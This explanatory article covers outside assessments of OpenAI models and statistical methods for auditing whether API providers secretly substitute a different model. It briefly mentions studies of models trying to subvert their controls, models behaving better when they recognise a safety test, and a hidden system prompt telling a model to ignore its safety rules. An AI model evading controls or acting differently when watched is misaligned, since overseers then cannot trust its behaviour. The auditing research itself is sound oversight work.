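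OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. According to OpenAI's description of the programme, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI offers them model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The first assessments focus on models during training and on their use inside OpenAI. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, and will examine whether models tried to subvert their controls during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. The records of what the models did are real, but the instructions came from OpenAI's staff or its training software, not the public.

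Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which its staff can study a handful of models with their full chains of thought, selected alignment tests, and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. This access does not include users' conversations. Transluce can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could check whether OpenAI's tests are recognisable as tests. To find out how well those tests predict behaviour with users, it would also need to know how often the tested behaviours occur in real use.

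Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share Mowshowitz's criticism of the programme.

An outsider could run a deployment simulation without reading private conversations. They would write the grading instructions, have the developer apply them to replayed conversations, and receive only the counts. Anthropic's pilot already uses a similar method for questions about existing conversations. The outsider would still have to trust the developer to draw the sample fairly and run the right model. P2NIA has the same weakness, since a platform supplies the data for its own fairness audit.

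## Choosing queries that tell two models apart

Anyone who relies on a company to run the right language model, including customers who buy access through a reseller, may want to check that it does. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider covertly runs a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated the problem as a statistical comparison between two sets of answers. It found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a model) for Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. The same comparison can show whether a model has changed since an earlier date.

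The most useful queries are those the candidate models answer differently, so "Name a bird" may work better than a request for medical advice.

### How much evidence one query gives

Suppose an auditor knows that model A answers yes to a certain question 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time. A yes is then 1.5 times as likely to come from A, and a no is 1.5 times as likely to come from B. The auditor can add up the logarithms of these ratios, counting +0.405 for each yes and −0.405 for each no. If A is giving the answers, the average gain per query is:

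a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Here a is the chance that A says yes and b is the chance that B does. The formula gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers, which is 0.081 in the example. Evidence of 100 to 1 in favour of A corresponds to a total of ln(100), or about 4.6, which takes about 57 queries on average.

| A says yes | B says yes | Average gain per query | Queries for 100 to 1 |
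|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.76 | 3 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.081 | 57 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.0031 | 1,480 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.0002 | 23,000 |

About half of audits that use 57 queries at 60% and 40% produce evidence weaker than 100 to 1 for A, and about 6% produce evidence that favours B, even though A gave every answer.

A gap of one percentage point is easier to detect at 99% than at 50%, because B then says no twice as often as A. But a small change to a model rarely shifts an answer that is nearly certain. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens (words or parts of words) are almost tied. A language model gives each token a score, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the highest one. At a temperature of 0.1, moving two tied scores 0.1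 apart raises the chance of one token from 50% to 73%, and an auditor can detect this with about 42 queries. If one token was already ahead by 1, losing 0.1 of that lead lowers its chance only from 99.995% to 99.988%, and detecting the change takes about 100,000 queries.

Chauvin and colleagues find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tested. Monitoring these prompts cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best black-box methods.

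### Questions that separate every pair

With more than two candidates, a question that separates A from B may be useless for separating B from C. Das and Gupta (2026), in *Identifying Intelligent Processes via Online Sequential Testing*, show that finding the cheapest set of probes that separates every pair is a set cover problem: each probe covers some of the pairs, and the set must cover them all. They also prove an upper limit on the number of queries needed to identify one of M models with an error rate of at most δ:

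(M − 1) × (8/η²) × ln((M − 1)/δ), with the part after (M − 1) rounded up

For every pair of candidates, at least one probe must have answer probabilities that differ by a total of η or more. This total is 0.4 when one model answers yes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With ten candidates and an error rate of 1%, the limit is about 3,070 queries. Das and Gupta derive this limit from a simple knockout tournament between the candidates, so an auditor who chooses each probe based on earlier answers may need far fewer.

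In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested how much the choice of questions matters. He recorded how often each of 94 language models gave each one-word answer to questions such as "Name a smell", then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have given them. Ten questions chosen to separate the models, asked twice each, identified the right model 81.1% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ten random questions. With 25 questions, the figures were 97.1% and 92.7%, so careful selection matters most when the auditor can send few queries. There was no clear best set, however. When Parikh selected questions separately on two halves of the data, only four of the first ten were the same (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile).

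### Ordinary prompts and a local copy of the model

A provider that spots an audit can answer the test queries with the genuine model, just as a model that recognises a safety test may behave better during it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid conspicuous questions by taking prompts from WildChat and sending each only once. Their test, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, requires the auditor to run a genuine copy of the advertised model, so it works only for models with public weights. It has five steps:

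1. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider and gets one answer.
2. The auditor's own copy gives 100 answers to the same prompt.
3. The auditor scores all the answers by how unexpected their tokens are. At each position, the copy ranks every possible token from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens used.
4. The auditor calculates r, the share of the copy's answers that score lower than the provider's, with a random adjustment for ties.
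5. After 100 prompts, the auditor checks whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the copy's answers, and about ten of the 100 values should lie in each tenth of the range. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

1/(12n) + sum of ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))² for i = 1 to n

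Here n is the number of prompts and r(i) is the i-th smallest value. The auditor reports a difference if a genuine model would produce a statistic at least this large less than 5% of the time. A substitute could escape detection if its answers differed from the genuine model's but were just as predictable, because the score reduces each answer to one number.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that sends some share of its requests to a substitute model. They averaged the test's detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. A useless test would score about 0.05, since it would raise false alarms 5% of the time. The hardest substitutes to detect were quantized copies, which store the original model's weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

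| Quantized copy | Everyday chats | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Mistral 7B, 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8 bits | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 7B, 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The test often detected 4-bit copies but could not distinguish the 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral from the originals. Everyday chats worked much better than programming tasks for the 4-bit Gemma, while mathematics worked best for the 8-bit Llama. When the provider instead added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules, the scores on everyday chats were between 0.86 and 0.90.

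### Five simple choices, repeated

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, audit relays, which are services that resell access to many models. They use only five prompts, each asking the model to choose from a short list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The auditor sends each prompt 50 times, for 250 requests in all, and compares the answers with 1,000 answers per prompt from a trusted source, usually the developer's own service. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, so the method also works for closed models.

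A standard chi-squared test gives a p-value for each prompt, and the auditor combines the p-values by averaging tan(π × (0.5 − p)). This gives great weight to small p-values, so one prompt that separates the models well can decide the result. If one prompt has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005.

Miao and colleagues tested 16 recent models, with each posing as every other, for a total of 240 substitutions. For four of the advertised models, they also varied the number of answers they collected per prompt. With 50 answers, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct for each model. With ten, accuracy fell to 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. But 15 of the 16 models tested under each advertised name were substitutes, so an auditor who always reported a substitution would have been right 93.75% of the time. The results with 50 answers are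 still strong, because they imply a false-alarm rate below 8%.

Each audit of these four models cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the reference answers. The detection rates are not comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues, because each of the 240 substitutions replaced one model entirely with another, while Zhu and colleagues tried to detect quantized copies and partial substitution. A relay can also detect five prompts repeated 50 times much more easily than 100 ordinary prompts sent once.

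### Informative and uninformative query sets

Sometimes an auditor wants to know whether a model has one particular property, such as having been trained on sensitive data. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, assume that the auditor has a collection of models known to have or lack the property, and can compare a new model's answers with theirs. They express how much two models, f and f′, differ in their answers to a query x as:

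squared distance = sum of α(x) × φ(f, f′) over all directions

A direction is one way the models differ, such as how much political material they learned from. φ is the difference between the two models in that direction, and α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the query brings out that difference. A query with α = 0 in every direction does not help tell the models apart.

If a share ρ of the available queries has α = 0 in a given direction, the chance that m random queries all miss that direction is ρ^m. The chance that even the best classifier does no better than guessing is at most the sum of these chances over all directions, plus a term that shrinks as the collection of known models grows. More queries reduce only the first part of this limit, so they can't make up for having too few known models. With one direction and ρ = 0.7, 13 queries bring the first part below 1%. With ρ = 0.95,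 it takes 90.

Helm and colleagues tried this on three tasks, using one set of queries designed to be informative and another designed to be irrelevant. The table gives the accuracy of a random forest, a standard classifier, with the informative queries. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Property to detect | Informative queries | 1 query | 10 queries | 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
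| Training on political questions | Political questions | 70% | 80% | 88% |
| Hidden instruction to favour natural, traditional remedies and products | Requests for recommendations | 61% | 75% | 96% |
| Access to a company's restricted documents | Questions about finance and staff | 83% | 99% | 100% |

The auditor may not know in advance which queries are informative. Helm and colleagues estimate α from a matrix with a row for each query and a column for each pair of models. They use singular value decomposition, which finds the main patterns in a matrix. In the restricted-documents task, ten queries classed as informative brought the error close to zero, while about 20 classed as uninformative still left it above 10%. The informative sets did at least as well as random ones in all three tasks, and the uninformative sets did no better than random ones.

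The method's classification of individual queries matched the intended division about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a different embedding model, it did no better than chance at finding the queries that would reveal the hidden instruction. The method looks for the largest differences between models without using their labels, so if the models differed more in writing style than in the property at issue, it could select queries that reveal style instead. Even the irrelevant queries allowed better-than-chance classification of the models, so few queries were useless.

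### Harmless differences and untested inputs

An audit can detect differences unrelated to model substitution. Zhu and colleagues compared their test with the one from *Model Equality Testing* on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face. The older test flagged the service every time because the service's answers lacked a leading space. When the researchers restored the space, the test flagged the service only 21% of the time. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, the genuine DeepSeek Flash failed at least 99% of audits after any of four moderate changes to its instructions, such as a request to answer in lower case.

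*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that when a provider added its own system prompt to a genuine model, the test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly reported a substitution 67% of the time and Zhu and colleagues' test 53%. *AgentProv*'s own test offers the model several equivalent tools, such as different calendar programs, and records which one it picks. It gave a false alarm 7% of the time. This lower sensitivity to system prompts helps an auditor who wants to know which weights the provider runs, but an auditor worried about hidden instructions to ignore safety rules needs a test that reacts to system prompts.

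Further evidence can sometimes explain why an endpoint's answers differ from those of the advertised model. Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and 92 matched the advertised model. One that advertised Kimi K2.5 answered like the older Kimi K2. Other providers' K2.5 did the same when Parikh turned off its reasoning, so the cause was probably a setting. Another advertised Llama 4 Maverick but answered like Google's Gemma 4. Its input charges exactly matched Gemma 4's token counts, and it usually identified itself as Gemma 4. The provider replied that it served Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. Parikh could not determine what the remaining two were running.

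A match also applies only to the queries tested. In Helm and colleagues' restricted-documents task, a chatbot with access to confidential staff records looks compliant if the auditor asks only about finance. Parikh's method always picks the closest model on record, so it could identify a modified copy of Llama as the original. A relay could pass Miao and colleagues' audit by using the genuine model for short questions and a cheaper one for long documents.

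Ordinary prompts reduce this risk but don't remove it. If a provider uses a substitute model only for medical questions, and these make up 2% of ordinary prompts, a test with 100 prompts will include about two of them, too few to noticeably change the Cramér–von Mises statistic. An auditor who needs to know which model answers medical questions has to send many medical questions, even if questions about birds and reptiles are better at telling most models apart.
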